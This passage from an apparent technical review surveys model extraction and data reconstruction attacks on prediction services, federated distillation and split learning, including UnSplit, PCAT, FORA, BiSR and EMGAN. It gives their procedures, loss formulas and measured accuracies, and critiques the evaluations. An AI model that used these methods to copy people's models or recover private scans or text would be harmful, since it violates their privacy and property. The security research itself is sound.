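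The victim has to answer for the original image and each of its m nudged versions, so each generated image takes m + 1 queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so nudging each one separately would take 3,073 queries, compared with two when m = 1.

The copy also needs answers to learn from. Truong and colleagues trained the generator once and the copy five times per cycle, on batches of 256 images. With m = 1, each cycle takes 2 × 256 = 512 queries for the generator and 5 × 256 = 1,280 for the copy, 1,792 in total. The copy gets 71% of the queries, compared with 31% when m = 10. A budget of 20 million queries allows about 11,000 cycles at m = 1.

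One random direction out of thousands gives a very poor estimate of the gradient, but the estimate always points towards more disagreement, which was enough to train the copy. The copy reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries with one or three directions, and after 20 million with ten. When the researchers randomly reversed the estimate half the time, accuracy never rose above 20%.

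With these settings, the copy of the SVHN classifier reached 95.2% accuracy after 2 million queries, against the victim's 96.2%. The CIFAR-10 copy reached 88.1% after 20 million queries and 89.9% after 30 million, against the victim's 95.5%. These query counts are from 2020 and are now mainly of historical interest. They also leave out the queries used to tune the attack, and Truong and colleagues say the results can be sensitive to tuning.

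Suitable real images worked much better than generated ones. In the same paper, 50,000 CIFAR-100 photographs produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy, higher than 20 million queries with generated images achieved. The victim in the photograph test was a smaller network, though equally accurate. For SVHN, random noise alone produced a copy with 84.1% accuracy, so the generator added about 11 points.

Rate limits affect this attack most. If a service allowed 10,000 queries a day, Atli and colleagues' version of Knockoff Nets would take ten days, while Truong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack would take about five and a half years. The owner would probably have replaced the model by then.

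There is also less evidence on harder tasks. Of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, 38 attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers and only eight attacked classifiers for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. None attacked a vision transformer, a newer type of network that has the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Fewer queries with pre-trained generators

A generator that starts from random weights needs many queries before it makes useful images. *DiMEx* (2026) calls this the cold-start problem and tries to avoid it by using a diffusion model already trained to make realistic images. The attack searches the diffusion model's compressed internal representation for useful images to send as queries. Its query budget is typically under 100,000.

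*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes a simpler procedure. The attacker writes text prompts for Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and sends each resulting picture to the victim once, since there is no gradient to estimate. It then trains the copy on the top class the victim predicts for each picture. The attack is limited to 5,000 queries, and training takes ten minutes on one graphics processor. The paper tests it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

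The 5,000 queries are 4,000 times fewer than the 20 million Truong and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, but the attacker starts with a public generator already trained on real images. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that such attacks rely implicitly on those images, although the literature, including their own review, classes the attacks as data-free. The queries may also again be unlike the target model's training data, because a generator trained mostly on everyday pictures may make poor retina scans.

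An attacker who can prompt for a picture of a frog already has a label for it. A fair test of what the victim contributes would therefore include a control that trains the same network on the same pictures, using the class named in the prompt as the label. The victim's contribution is the improvement over that control, which may be small for frogs but considerable for categories that only the victim's owner has defined.

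### Extraction from labels alone

The gradient estimate fails when the victim returns only its top class. A nudge of 0.001 almost never changes the class, so the difference is nearly always zero and the generator learns nothing from it. Researchers have since designed data-free attacks for label-only services, and the Stable Diffusion study lists DFMS and DisGuide among them. A generator can, for example, follow the copy's gradients, which require no queries to the victim.

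Cryptographers instead try to calculate the victim's parameters from labels. They study networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Such a network is linear within any region where no neuron switches on or off, so the boundary between two classes is flat there. The boundary can bend where a neuron switches, and an attacker who finds these bends gets equations for the weights.

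Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that some neurons in deep networks are almost always on. These neurons hardly ever produce a bend, but leaving out even one causes a noticeable error. Waiting for one to switch becomes exponentially harder with depth, so the claim that an earlier attack's effort grows only polynomially does not always hold. Ito and colleagues propose a method called cross-layer extraction to get around the problem.

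Ito, Miura and Todo later carried out a complete attack using labels alone (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, 2026). Their method recovers the signs of the weights without extra queries for that step. They copied MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of labels. Fully connected networks of this size have about 14,000 parameters, compared with more than 1.6 million in one of the digit classifiers that McMahan and colleagues trained by federated averaging. The result shows that hiding the probabilities does not in principle protect a small network, but it is weak evidence about the models that hospitals or drug companies are likely to train together.

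### When the server picks the public inputs

Two studies of federated distillation have tested attacks on clients' data by a server that controls the public inputs. Xiao and colleagues' server generated images to find out what a private class looks like, and Shi and colleagues' server chose inputs to test whether a record was in the training data. Neither study measured how much a server's choice of inputs improves a copy of a client's model, so the results from prediction services give only a rough estimate of that improvement.

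The server has some advantages over a customer. Clients have to answer to take part, so there is no separate rate limit, and they usually send logits. The server can also use one set of public inputs to get answers from every client. Whether it gets enough answers to copy a model depends on the method. With 5,000 public inputs per round, as in FedMD, the server would need one round to get as many answers from each client as the Stable Diffusion attack used (5,000), and 20 rounds to match Atli and colleagues' Knockoff Nets tests (100,000). Matching the 20 million in Truong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack would take 4,000 rounds, whereas Wan and colleagues' longest runs had 30.

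Gradient estimates are even harder because the victim keeps changing. If the server sent an image in one round and its nudged version in the next, the difference would include everything the client had learned in between. If that learning changed the disagreement by 0.1, dividing by a step of 0.001 would turn the change into an error of 100. The server would have to send both versions in the same round, which allows at most 2,500 pairs among 5,000 inputs.

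Selecting natural images fits the protocol much better. After each round, the server can update its copy, run it on a large pool of images and choose the most informative ones for the next round. Changing the images would give up some of the benefit of AdaMSA's averaging, and no published comparison shows whether new inputs or averaging helps more. New inputs probably help more when the public dataset is small, and averaging probably helps more when the clients add noise to their logits.

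Even a server that isn't copying a model has a reason to choose good inputs, because unrelated public images made the clients' own models much less accurate in Wan and colleagues' tests. Meaningless generated images could do similar damage, and a client might notice them. Images close to the clients' private data would improve both the collaboration and the copy, so a client could not tell from the selection alone whether the server intended to copy.

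The number of exchanges limits this kind of selection. A broker in Lhasa's position has one exchange per target, so it can pick inputs it expects to be informative, but it cannot use a company's answers to decide what to ask that company next.

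## Split learning: the server copies the client's part

In split learning, the server usually holds most of the network, but it cannot make a prediction without the client's part. It receives the client's activations and often the labels. Unlike an outside customer, it cannot send its own image to the client's part and record the output.

*PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) describes a commercial reason for the server to copy the client's part. One company supplies computing power, another supplies data, and they share the revenue from the finished model. If the first company copies the client's part, it has a complete network and no longer needs its partner. A copy also helps the server reconstruct the client's private inputs. The server can run its own images through the copy, train a second network to turn the resulting activations back into images, and apply that network to the client's activations.

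Under the basic protocol, several clients are no harder to attack than one, because they train in turn, each starting from the previous client's weights, so there is only one client part to copy. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes split federated learning, in which clients train in parallel and regularly upload their parts to a second server for averaging. A company that runs both servers already has the averaged client part and doesn't need to copy it.

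### UnSplit: guessing the inputs and the weights

*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) assumes a semi-honest server that knows the architecture of the client's part but has neither its weights nor any data similar to the client's. The paper argues that this assumption is realistic because the researcher who runs the server may also have designed the network that hospitals train as clients.

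The server observes the activations h = f(θ, x) but knows neither the weights θ nor the input x. It starts with random guesses θ̃ and x̃ and alternates between two steps until the activations match:

1. Keep θ̃ fixed and adjust x̃ to minimise MSE(f(θ̃, x̃), h) + λ TV(x̃).
2. Keep x̃ fixed and adjust θ̃ to minimise MSE(f(θ̃, x̃), h).

MSE is the mean squared error between the two sets of activations. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so this term favours smooth images. Erdoğan and colleagues set its weight λ to 0.1 for client parts of up to three layers and to 1 for deeper ones. Adjusting the image and the model's weights at the same time often gave poor results. Recovering one image took one to five minutes on a personal computer.

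The server can match the client's activations perfectly and still have the wrong weights. In a layer without bias terms, halving every pixel and doubling every weight leaves the activations unchanged. More generally, if h = Wx, then h = (WA⁻¹)(Ax) for any invertible matrix A. The known architecture and the preference for smooth images rule out many of these alternatives, but not all.

The table gives the accuracy of the copies in percent. The copied layers cannot classify images alone, so these figures are presumably for the copied layers joined to the server's part.

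| Layers in the client part | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.45 | 86.11 | 58.03 |
| 2 | 95.69 | 84.34 | 54.02 |
| 3 | 93.75 | 81.24 | 55.15 |
| 4 | 76.27 | 66.17 | 43.69 |
| 5 | 65.27 | 11.54 | 46.75 |
| 6 | 63.30 | 16.12 | 18.54 |
| Original network | 98 | 88 | 71 |

UnSplit did well on the two simpler datasets when the client held up to three layers. On CIFAR-10, it lost 13 points of accuracy with a single layer, and with six layers the copy was not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Each extra layer adds unknown weights to a search that already has many possible answers. Erdoğan and colleagues don't report fidelity, but the accuracies of the original and the one-layer MNIST copy imply that the two agreed on at least 95% of test images.

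### PCAT: training a copy against the server part

The Pseudo-Client Attack (PCAT) avoids this search and doesn't require knowing the client's architecture. Gao and Zhang observe that the server part has learned to process the client's activations, so a new client part will do the same job as the real one if it produces activations the server part can classify correctly. To train the new part, the server needs a small set of labelled examples for the same task.

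In the simpler version of the attack, the server waits until training is over, freezes its server part s and trains the copy f̃ to minimise

Σᵢ H(yᵢ, s(f̃(xᵢ)))

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the server's own examples and labels, and H is the cross-entropy. In the full version, the server trains the copy during the real training. Each step works as follows:

1. The client sends its activations and labels.
2. The server picks examples of its own with the same labels and runs them through the copy and the current server part.
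3. It uses the resulting error to update the copy.
4. It completes the normal training step for the client, returns the correct gradient and updates the server part using only the client's data.

The client receives exactly the gradients it would receive from an honest server, so it has no sign of the attack.

Training the copy alongside the client made a large difference when the server had very little data. With one example of each digit, a network that the server trained alone reached 51.33% accuracy on MNIST. A copy trained against the finished server part reached 83.05%, and one trained alongside the client reached 90.7%. The original network scored 99.18%.

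Gao and Zhang's explanation is that the intermediate versions of the server part give the copy a series of targets that lead it towards the real client part. With only ten images, many different client parts would give the right answers when joined to the finished server part, and most of them would do badly on new images. Each earlier version responds to activations somewhat differently, so a copy that has to work with many versions in turn is probably less likely to fit those ten images by accident. Copies trained this way also produced activations closer to the client's.

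The earliest versions are less useful because the server part has not yet learned much. In one test, skipping the first 100 batches raised the copy's accuracy from 89.57% to 91.05%. Matching the labels in step 2 reduced the copy's shortfall on CIFAR-10 from 9.06 to 6.01 points.

The next table gives Gao and Zhang's main results, again as accuracy in percent. Here the client held the first two blocks of layers.

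| Dataset and network | Server's labelled images | Trained on these alone | Copy, trained afterwards | Copy, trained alongside | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 50 | 63.38 | 91.67 | 96.89 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 2,500 | 74.16 | 85.62 | 89.48 | 93.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNet | 2,000 | 13.62 | 69.80 | 73.46 | about 80 |

The networks that the server trained alone are a useful control that the AdaMSA tests lack. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the server gained about 60 points from access to the server part. The CIFAR-10 control is weaker, because a server with plenty of unlabelled images could train on those too. Jagielski and colleagues reached 87.98% with MixMatch, so such a server might come close to PCAT's 89.48% without an attack.

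The server also had less to learn than these accuracies suggest. In a standard LeNet-5, the first two convolutional layers hold about 2,600 of roughly 61,500 parameters. In VGG16, the client's four convolutional layers hold about 260,000 of 14.6 million. The server already had the remaining 96% and 98% of the parameters, trained on the client's data, which helps explain how a few images could be enough.

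A more serious limitation is that the server's images in these tests came from the client's private training set. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), which presents a rival attack, objects that this contradicts the purpose of split learning, since the server should not have the client's data. But Gao and Zhang also tested PCAT with images from a separate part of the same datasets. With ten images per digit, the copy reached 98.01% accuracy on MNIST. With 20 images per class, it reached 82.77% on CIFAR-10, about ten points below the original, although the client held only the first block. PCAT therefore needs labelled data that closely resembles the client's records, but not the records themselves.

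### U-shaped networks and disguised labels

In the U-shaped variant, the server has to copy both the first and the last layers to get a working network, and it has no access to the client's labels. Gao and Zhang trained stand-ins for both at once, and the completed network reached 96.98% on MNIST with 25 images per class. On CIFAR-10 with 250 images per class, it reached 93.28%, compared with 89.42% in the ordinary arrangement with the same number of images. It is unclear why the attack would do better when the server has less information, so the 93.28% figure calls for some caution.

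UnSplit includes a separate method for recovering hidden labels. The server tries every possible label on a copy of the client's last layers and picks the one whose gradient is closest to the gradient it received. Erdoğan and colleagues recovered every label when the client kept only one final layer. In Gao and Zhang's tests with two final layers, this method got 9.1% of labels right on MNIST, about the same as guessing, while PCAT got 96.58%.

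A client might also disguise its labels by replacing them with a secret code, for example by labeling every cat as a 7. The server's part of the model then learns the wrong mapping, which interferes with training a copy on real labels. *Functionality and Data Stealing by Pseudo-Client Attack and Target Defenses* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) extends PCAT to handle this. According to Liu and colleagues, the server replaces the compromised top layers with new ones and keeps the middle layers, which still extract useful features. It trains several such models in parallel and selects the best match.

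### Depth, data and architecture

PCAT works better than UnSplit on deeper client parts, but its copies still get worse as the client part deepens. Gao and Zhang cut MobileNet at four successively deeper points for Tiny ImageNet, and the copies reached 79.01%, 78.23%, 75.33% and 68.63%. With a deeper client part, the server part holds less of what the network has learned, so the copy has to learn more from the server's few images.

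Moving the cut deeper also gives the client more computation to do. In LeNet-5, the first two convolutional layers already account for about 85% of the computation, according to Gao and Zhang's operation counts. A client with a weak device may not be able to run enough layers to stop PCAT.

Gao and Zhang's comparison with UnSplit overstates the difference between the attacks. With two layers on the client, they report accuracies of 96.79% for PCAT and 63.3% for UnSplit on MNIST, and 78.57% and 22.12% on CIFAR-10. Three of their four UnSplit figures match Erdoğan and colleagues' results for client parts of three, four and six layers, so the two papers seem to count layers differently. The original CIFAR-10 networks also differed, with 71% accuracy in one study and 93.2% in the other. UnSplit used no images, whereas PCAT had 50 labelled images per class from the client's own CIFAR-10 data.

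The amount of data PCAT needs depends on the task. Giving the server 25 images per class instead of 1 raised the copy's accuracy from 90.77% to 97.91% on MNIST and from 45.40% to 77.11% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 49.03% with 10 images per class to 89.42% with 250. For a medical task, even a few hundred labelled scans could be expensive, though a hospital running the server might already have them.

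The server doesn't need examples of every class to copy the client's part. When Gao and Zhang removed the digit 3 from the server's images, the completed network still recognised 94.95% of threes. When they removed deer from the CIFAR-10 images, it recognised 70.2% of deer, compared with 95.2% for the original. The server's part had already learned to tell these classes apart, so the copy only had to supply suitable features, many of which it could learn from other digits and animals. A hospital with an unusual group of patients therefore cannot assume that its client part is safe just because the server has no records of that group.

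Using the wrong architecture for the copy matters mainly when the copy is too simple. On MNIST, a copy with the client's architecture reached 97.17%, a more complex one 97.13% and a simpler one only 73.60%. On CIFAR-10, the three reached 88.90%, 88.35% and 87.54%, and a copy built from residual blocks, a different type of component, reached 84.96%. Keeping the client's architecture secret should hinder UnSplit, but it offers little protection against PCAT.

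### FORA: matching the statistics of the activations

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* presents the Feature-Oriented Reconstruction Attack (FORA), which needs neither the client's architecture nor labels. The server has auxiliary images roughly similar to the client's, such as other people's faces. It trains a copy of the client's part of the model so that the copy's activations on these images resemble the client's activations on its private images.

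The server can't compare activations image by image, because it doesn't have the client's images. It compares whole collections of activations instead, using two measures. A discriminator D estimates the probability that a set of activations came from the real client, and the copy f̂ learns to fool it. A second term compares averages of the two collections after a function φ has transformed them:

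log(1 − D(f̂(x_aux))) + ‖mean φ(f̂(x_aux)) − mean φ(f(x_priv))‖

The copy learns to minimise this sum during normal training. The function φ combines several kernels, so the second term can detect differences in the shape of the two distributions as well as in their averages.

Two functions can produce the same distribution of outputs without being the same function. For example, if inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, f(x) = x and f̂(x) = −x have the same output distribution but disagree on every input except zero. Such mismatches are less likely with real networks and images, but a copy could still pass FORA's test and give poor predictions when joined to the server's part.

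The researchers tested FORA against a MobileNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA faces. The server had 5,000 or 10,000 images from other collections and used a different type of network for its copy. At the second cut point on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the copy's activations and the client's was 0.81 for FORA, 0.59 for PCAT and 0.20 for UnSplit. On CelebA, the figures were 0.78, 0.48 and 0.33.

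The researchers evaluated FORA mainly by the structural similarity of its recovered images to the originals, where 1 means identical. At the first three of four successive cut points on CIFAR-10, FORA scored 0.926, 0.830 and 0.622, better than PCAT's 0.853, 0.642 and 0.291, even though PCAT had 5% of the client's private images. At the fourth, FORA failed completely, scoring 0.030 to PCAT's 0.121.

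The choice of auxiliary images mattered much more for faces than for everyday objects. Using images from CelebA's own test set instead of another face collection raised the score at the second cut from 0.476 to 0.777. The same change on CIFAR-10 raised it only from 0.830 to 0.832. Using a fifth of the auxiliary images reduced quality only slightly, and the choice among three types of network for the copy made little difference.

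### Hijacking the client's training

UnSplit, PCAT and FORA leave the training undisturbed. In the earlier feature-space hijacking attack, from *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020), a malicious server takes control of the training. The server uses public images to train an encoder, which turns images into features, and a decoder, which turns features back into images. It then sends the client false gradients that train the client part to produce features like the encoder's. Once the features are similar enough, the decoder can turn the client's private activations into images.

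In this attack, the client's network becomes a copy of the server's encoder, instead of the server copying the client's part. The client's network stops learning the agreed task, so the server has no useful client part to steal, as Erdoğan and colleagues and Gao and Zhang both point out. Clients can also detect the original attack from the gradients they receive. In normal training, gradients for images with the same label are more alike than gradients for images with different labels. Hijacking ignores the labels, which removes most of this difference.

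Liu and colleagues describe a later attack, SIA, in which the server keeps training the client on the agreed task while it hijacks the features, so the client's part might remain valuable enough to copy. But a server that only needs a copy of the function has little reason to risk sending false gradients, because PCAT can make the copy without them.

### Copying the function is not the same as recovering the data

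Erdoğan and colleagues' results show that UnSplit could recover the client's images even when it copied the client's part poorly. On Fashion-MNIST with a two-layer client part, the copy reached 84.34% accuracy, and the recovered images had a mean squared error of 0.197. With six layers, accuracy fell to 16.12%, but the image error was lower, at 0.152. UnSplit also recovered recognisable images from client parts with random, untrained weights.

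PCAT's copies can classify accurately because Gao and Zhang trained them to work with the server part. In the FORA tests, FORA's copy produced activations closer to the client's than PCAT's copies did, and usually better images, but the main comparison doesn't measure how accurately FORA's copy classifies. PCAT's accuracies are therefore more useful than FORA's images for judging whether a competitor could run the model alone. The images matter more to a hospital worried about patient scans.

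Reviews from 2025 tend to blur the distinction between copying the client's part and reconstructing its data. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) lists functionality stealing as a data reconstruction attack. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025) describes a shift from easily detected hijacking to quieter attacks such as PCAT and FORA, which it discusses under data reconstruction. It also says that PCAT optimises the server part to reconstruct private inputs, but in Gao and Zhang's PCAT the server part trains only on the agreed task. *Split Happens* (2025), which proposes a cryptographic defence (function secret sharing), defines model inversion as recovering inputs and then using them to train a model that works like the client's. A high success rate for "inversion" or "reconstruction" may therefore not show how well the client's part was copied.

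### Split fine-tuning of language models

Liu and colleagues describe how companies can use split learning, in its basic or U-shaped form, to adapt a large language model to their own documents when their computers are too small to train the whole model. The parties usually start from a public model.

When the client fine-tunes a public model, the server can download the same model before training starts and obtain the client's initial layers exactly. Fine-tuning then changes those layers, but often only slightly. Chen and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, call this the "not-too-far" assumption and base an attack called BiSR on it. BiSR uses the public weights to train a network that turns activations back into text, then refines the result using the gradients the client sends.

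Labels are also more sensitive in this setting. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so its labels are the input text shifted by one position. A client that sends its labels to the server therefore reveals its text.

Recent studies of these systems mostly focus on recovering text and assume the attacker has access to the client part. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives its attacker the client's current weights after every local training step, to make the test of its defence harder. In *What Does the Server See?* (2026), which studies a model already in use, the attacker adjusts a made-up prompt until the client part produces activations like those the server observed. Both attacks start with the knowledge of the client part that UnSplit and PCAT try to obtain.

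Liu and colleagues mark the methods that were designed for language models or tested on them, and they do not mark UnSplit, PCAT or FORA. These attacks' results on small image classifiers are weak evidence about language models, where the client part may contain billions of parameters and the output is text instead of one of ten classes. But the server may not need these attacks if the public layers still work well with its fine-tuned part.

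A test of copying should therefore use the public model's first and last layers as a control. Suppose the complete fine-tuned model answers 80% of a company's test questions correctly, and the server's part scores 78% when joined to the unchanged public layers. A copy that scores 79% has gained only one point from the attack. If the control scores only 40%, an attacker has much more to gain by copying the client's part. The control could score this low if the client trains its layers heavily on specialised documents, or deliberately moves them away from the public weights, as some defences do.

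## Split learning: a client copies the server's part

Unlike the server, a client in split learning can choose the inputs. It can run any image through its own layers, attach any label, and receive the gradient of the loss from the server. But in the basic protocol, the server does not have to send the client the network's predictions.

Li, Rakin and colleagues tested how much of the server part such a client can copy in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (2023). In split federated learning, every client works with the same averaged client part. This suits a company that hosts the training and wants to keep the resulting model to itself, because a client that leaves takes only the client part, whereas in federated averaging it takes the whole model.

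The attacker, like every client, knows the client part exactly. Li and colleagues assume that it also knows the server part's architecture and loss function, but not its weights. The attacker receives gradients but no predictions. It may have a small share of the real training data, natural images of other classes, or, like a free-rider that contributes no data, only random noise.

### What a gradient reveals

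Suppose the server part were a single linear function of the activations, f(h) = w·h. Its gradient with respect to h is w, so one query would reveal every weight. With a layer of ReLU neurons in between, the function becomes

f(h) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(0, aᵢ·h)

and its gradient is the sum of wᵢaᵢ over the neurons that are on. If the attacker shifts h until neuron i switches, the gradient jumps by wᵢaᵢ if the neuron came on and by −wᵢaᵢ if it went off. The gradient doesn't show which of the two happened, so the attacker learns the product only up to its sign. Li and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Milli and others, say that finding the sign takes a prediction. They therefore gave up on exact recovery beyond one layer and trained approximate copies instead.

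### Five ways to train the copy

All five attacks keep the real client part and train a new server part on top of it, starting from random weights. They differ in where the training examples come from.

- Craft needs no real data. The attacker starts from a random image, assigns it a class, and uses the returned gradients to adjust the image until the server part classifies it that way with little error. It then trains the copy on many such images. At 20 adjustments per image, 100,000 queries yield 5,000 images.
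- GAN also needs no real data. The attacker uses the gradients to train a generator that makes images of any requested class, then trains the copy on the generator's output. Truong and colleagues' generator looked for images on which victim and copy disagreed, but this requires predictions, so here the generator simply minimises the victim's error.
- Gradient matching needs natural images similar to the private ones. The attacker queries each image with several labels and trains the copy to return the same gradients as the victim.
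- Train needs some of the real training data with labels. The attacker trains the copy on them in the ordinary way and sends no special queries.
- SoftTrain needs the same data but adds gradients. The attacker queries each image with every possible label. The more closely a wrong label's gradient points in the same direction as the right one's, the more weight that label gets in a soft target.

If f is the client part, s the real server part and s̃ the copy, gradient matching minimises

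‖∇ₓ ℓ(s̃(f(x)), y) − ∇ₓ ℓ(s(f(x)), y)‖²

for each image x and label y. The server returns the gradient only as far as the activations, and the client carries it back through its own layers to x. Minimising this loss requires derivatives of derivatives, which made it the slowest of the attacks. It took about an hour and a half on one graphics card, while Train took about five minutes.

### Results with a frozen server part

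The victim was a VGG-11, an 11-layer network, with 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the frozen tests, the server part did not change during the attack, which may roughly match what happens when clients fine-tune a finished model. The attacker had 100,000 gradient queries, and Train and SoftTrain also had 1,000 real training images. In the other tests, ten clients trained the network from scratch, and Train and SoftTrain had 5,000 images. The table shows the copies' accuracy in percent by the number of layers on the server.

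| Attack | Frozen, 2 layers | Frozen, 5 | Frozen, 8 | Still training, 2 | Still training, 5 | Still training, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | 91.64 | 83.46 | 35.48 | 85.99 | 35.58 | 15.34 |
| GAN | 91.86 | 84.93 | 18.82 | 85.99 | 40.03 | 17.49 |
| Gradient matching | 92.02 | 80.28 | 12.45 | 53.06 | 12.13 | 10.88 |
| Train | 92.05 | 90.82 | 70.28 | 90.58 | 89.86 | 78.64 |
| SoftTrain | 91.99 | 90.48 | 71.32 | 90.31 | 87.02 | 56.78 |
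| Same images, no client part | 49.64 | 49.64 | 49.64 | 72.63 | 72.63 | 72.63 |

With two server layers, every attack on the frozen model succeeded. In a standard VGG-11, the last three layers only combine features that the convolutional layers have already extracted, so the client already had the layers that extract the features. Attackers without training data still reached 80% to 85% accuracy with five server layers, but only 12% to 35% with eight, where guessing gives 10%.

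Li and colleagues chose the best settings for each attack and reported the highest accuracy reached during training. A real attacker without a test set could not do this. This selection may be why a few copies appear slightly more accurate than the victim.

Cutting the budget to 10,000 queries reduced five-layer accuracy to 76.67% for Craft, 80.57% for GAN and 65.77% for gradient matching. With 1,000 queries, most attacks still worked on fewer than four layers. Guessing the server part's architecture slightly wrong made little difference to Train, but reduced gradient matching's accuracy to between 11% and 18%. Gradient matching also depended on suitable images, doing much worse with MNIST digits than with CIFAR-100 photographs.

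### The best attack uses no gradients

Train was at or near the top in every column, although it uses nothing from the server except the client part of the model, which every participant receives. The other clients' data and the server's gradients have already shaped the layers in that part, so they extract features that suit the task. The attacker only has to learn to use these features, which takes far fewer examples than learning them from scratch.

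This makes Train the natural control for the gradient attacks, because it shows what a client could do with its own part of the model and its own data. Gradients added little on CIFAR-10, where SoftTrain scored 0.3 points lower than Train with five frozen layers and 1 point higher with eight. They helped more on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes. With five server layers, Train reached 67.70% accuracy and SoftTrain 74.46%, compared with the victim's 74.62%.

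The five-layer Train copy also agreed with the victim on 94.84% of test images, although the attacker had never queried the victim. The two models disagreed on 5.2% of images, which is lower than either model's error rate (8.1% and 9.2%). Jiang and colleagues' separately trained networks disagreed about as often as they erred, so this pair agreed more than two unconnected networks probably would. The most likely reason is that the two models share the client's part. High fidelity in split learning can therefore come from layers the attacker was given, not from anything it extracted. With two frozen layers, gradient matching did raise agreement, from Train's 99.29% to 99.87%.

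The control in the table's last row is less convincing because the entire network was trained in the ordinary way on the attacker's labelled images alone, without the unlabelled images that made Jagielski and colleagues' MixMatch copy so much better. An attacker with many unlabelled photographs may gain much less from joining the federation than the rise from 49.64% to 90.82% suggests.

It is also unclear how much Train's accuracy falls when the attacker's data covers only some classes. Li and colleagues report 88.90% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker has data from five of the ten classes and copies five server layers. But a new server part that never saw the other five classes would not learn to predict them, so it could score at most about 50% on a balanced test. The attacker may have had more data than the description implies.

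### Harder tasks

The attacks were much weaker on datasets with more classes. Against a frozen CIFAR-100 classifier with 68.64% accuracy, gradient matching reached 68.76% with two server layers to copy, 57.87% with four and 1.28% with five. Craft fell from 66.44% with two layers to 15.40% with five. Train, given 1,000 images (about ten per class), was more than 20 points less accurate than the victim at five layers. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Train was about 10 points less accurate than the victim with only two server layers to copy.

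Li and colleagues also conclude that some architectures, including MobileNetV2, resist copying better than VGG-11. That holds for Train, Craft and GAN on CIFAR-10 with five server layers, but gradient matching did much better on a frozen MobileNetV2 than on VGG-11, reaching 91.86% accuracy compared with the victim's 93.82%. Five server layers hide a smaller share of MobileNetV2, where each layer is a block, than of VGG-11, so the two results are not for the same amount of hidden model.

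A partial copy may be enough for an attacker who wants to fool the victim. Using Train's copies, Li and colleagues altered images to make the victim assign them to a particular wrong class. This worked every time when the server held five layers and 34.2% of the time when it held eight.

### When the server allows predictions

Li and colleagues advise servers to block predictions because older attacks work very well when predictions are available. Knockoff Nets and the similar CopyCat CNN produced accurate copies from CIFAR-100 photographs even when the server held many layers. Truong and colleagues' generator attack accurately copied a five-layer server part with 2 million queries, a tenth of the number they had used against a complete CIFAR-10 classifier.

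The server can withhold predictions during training, but a client needs them later to use the finished network. In the U-shaped variant, the server must send its output even during training, because the client's last layers take it as input.

Even in the basic protocol, gradients can give predictions away. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for label y is

g_y = Jᵀ(q − e_y)

where q is the list of the network's probabilities, J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations, and e_y is 1 for class y and 0 for the others. Weighting each label's gradient by that class's probability and adding them up gives

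Σ_y q_y g_y = Jᵀ(q − q) = 0

A client that sends the same activations once with each label knows all the g_y and can usually solve this equation for q. With two classes, the lengths of the gradients are enough. If the gradient for "dog" is nine times as long as the one for "cat", the network gives "cat" a probability of 90%.

A client would need ten gradient queries to recover one prediction on CIFAR-10, so a budget of 100,000 queries would yield 10,000 predictions. The calculation works only if the client receives exact gradients for individual examples and the server's weights stay fixed between queries. Batch normalisation could also disrupt the calculation, because it makes one example's output depend on others in the batch. None of Li and colleagues' five attacks uses the gradients this way, so their results may understate what a client can copy from a frozen server part. An assessor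 should not assume that blocking predictions keeps them secret if clients can submit any label.

### When the server part is still changing

The right half of the table covers attacks made while the clients are still training the network. The same query returns a different gradient each time the server updates its weights, so gradients collected over many steps don't all come from the same model. Li and colleagues waited until epoch 160 of 200, when the network was changing slowly, but gradient matching still fell from 80.28% to 12.13% at five layers. It gave meaningful results only if the attacker discarded all but the last few gradients collected before training ended.

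Craft and GAN also lost more than 40 points at five layers. Li and colleagues write that these attacks reach about 86% in this setting with five server layers, but their results show that figure only for two. The attack also lowered the victim's accuracy by 2 to 3 points, because the server was learning from noise images and wrong labels. Train, which sends neither, kept working.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EMGAN*, found a way to use the shifting gradients. Their attacker starts training its copy in the first epoch instead of near the end, on images from generators that it trains through the gradients. It rotates among ten generators, because a single one tends to produce nearly identical images for each class. It also blends a second image into each generated one:

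x = clip(x_gen + αx₂, −1, 1)

Here x₂ is a real image if the attacker has one and another generated image otherwise, α is a random blending strength, and clipping keeps pixel values in range. The generator learns to produce images that the server part still recognises after blending.

The tests used VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with five server layers and five clients, one of them the attacker. Without any real data, the copy reached 81.25% accuracy, compared with 45.45% for the earlier GAN attack and 89.18% for the victim. Starting early accounted for most of the improvement, raising the copy to 74.06% on its own. With 50 real images, the copy reached 83.65%, compared with 71.71% for Train. With 200 images, the gap was smaller, at 85.85% against 83.35%. These are final accuracies, not the highest reached during the attack.

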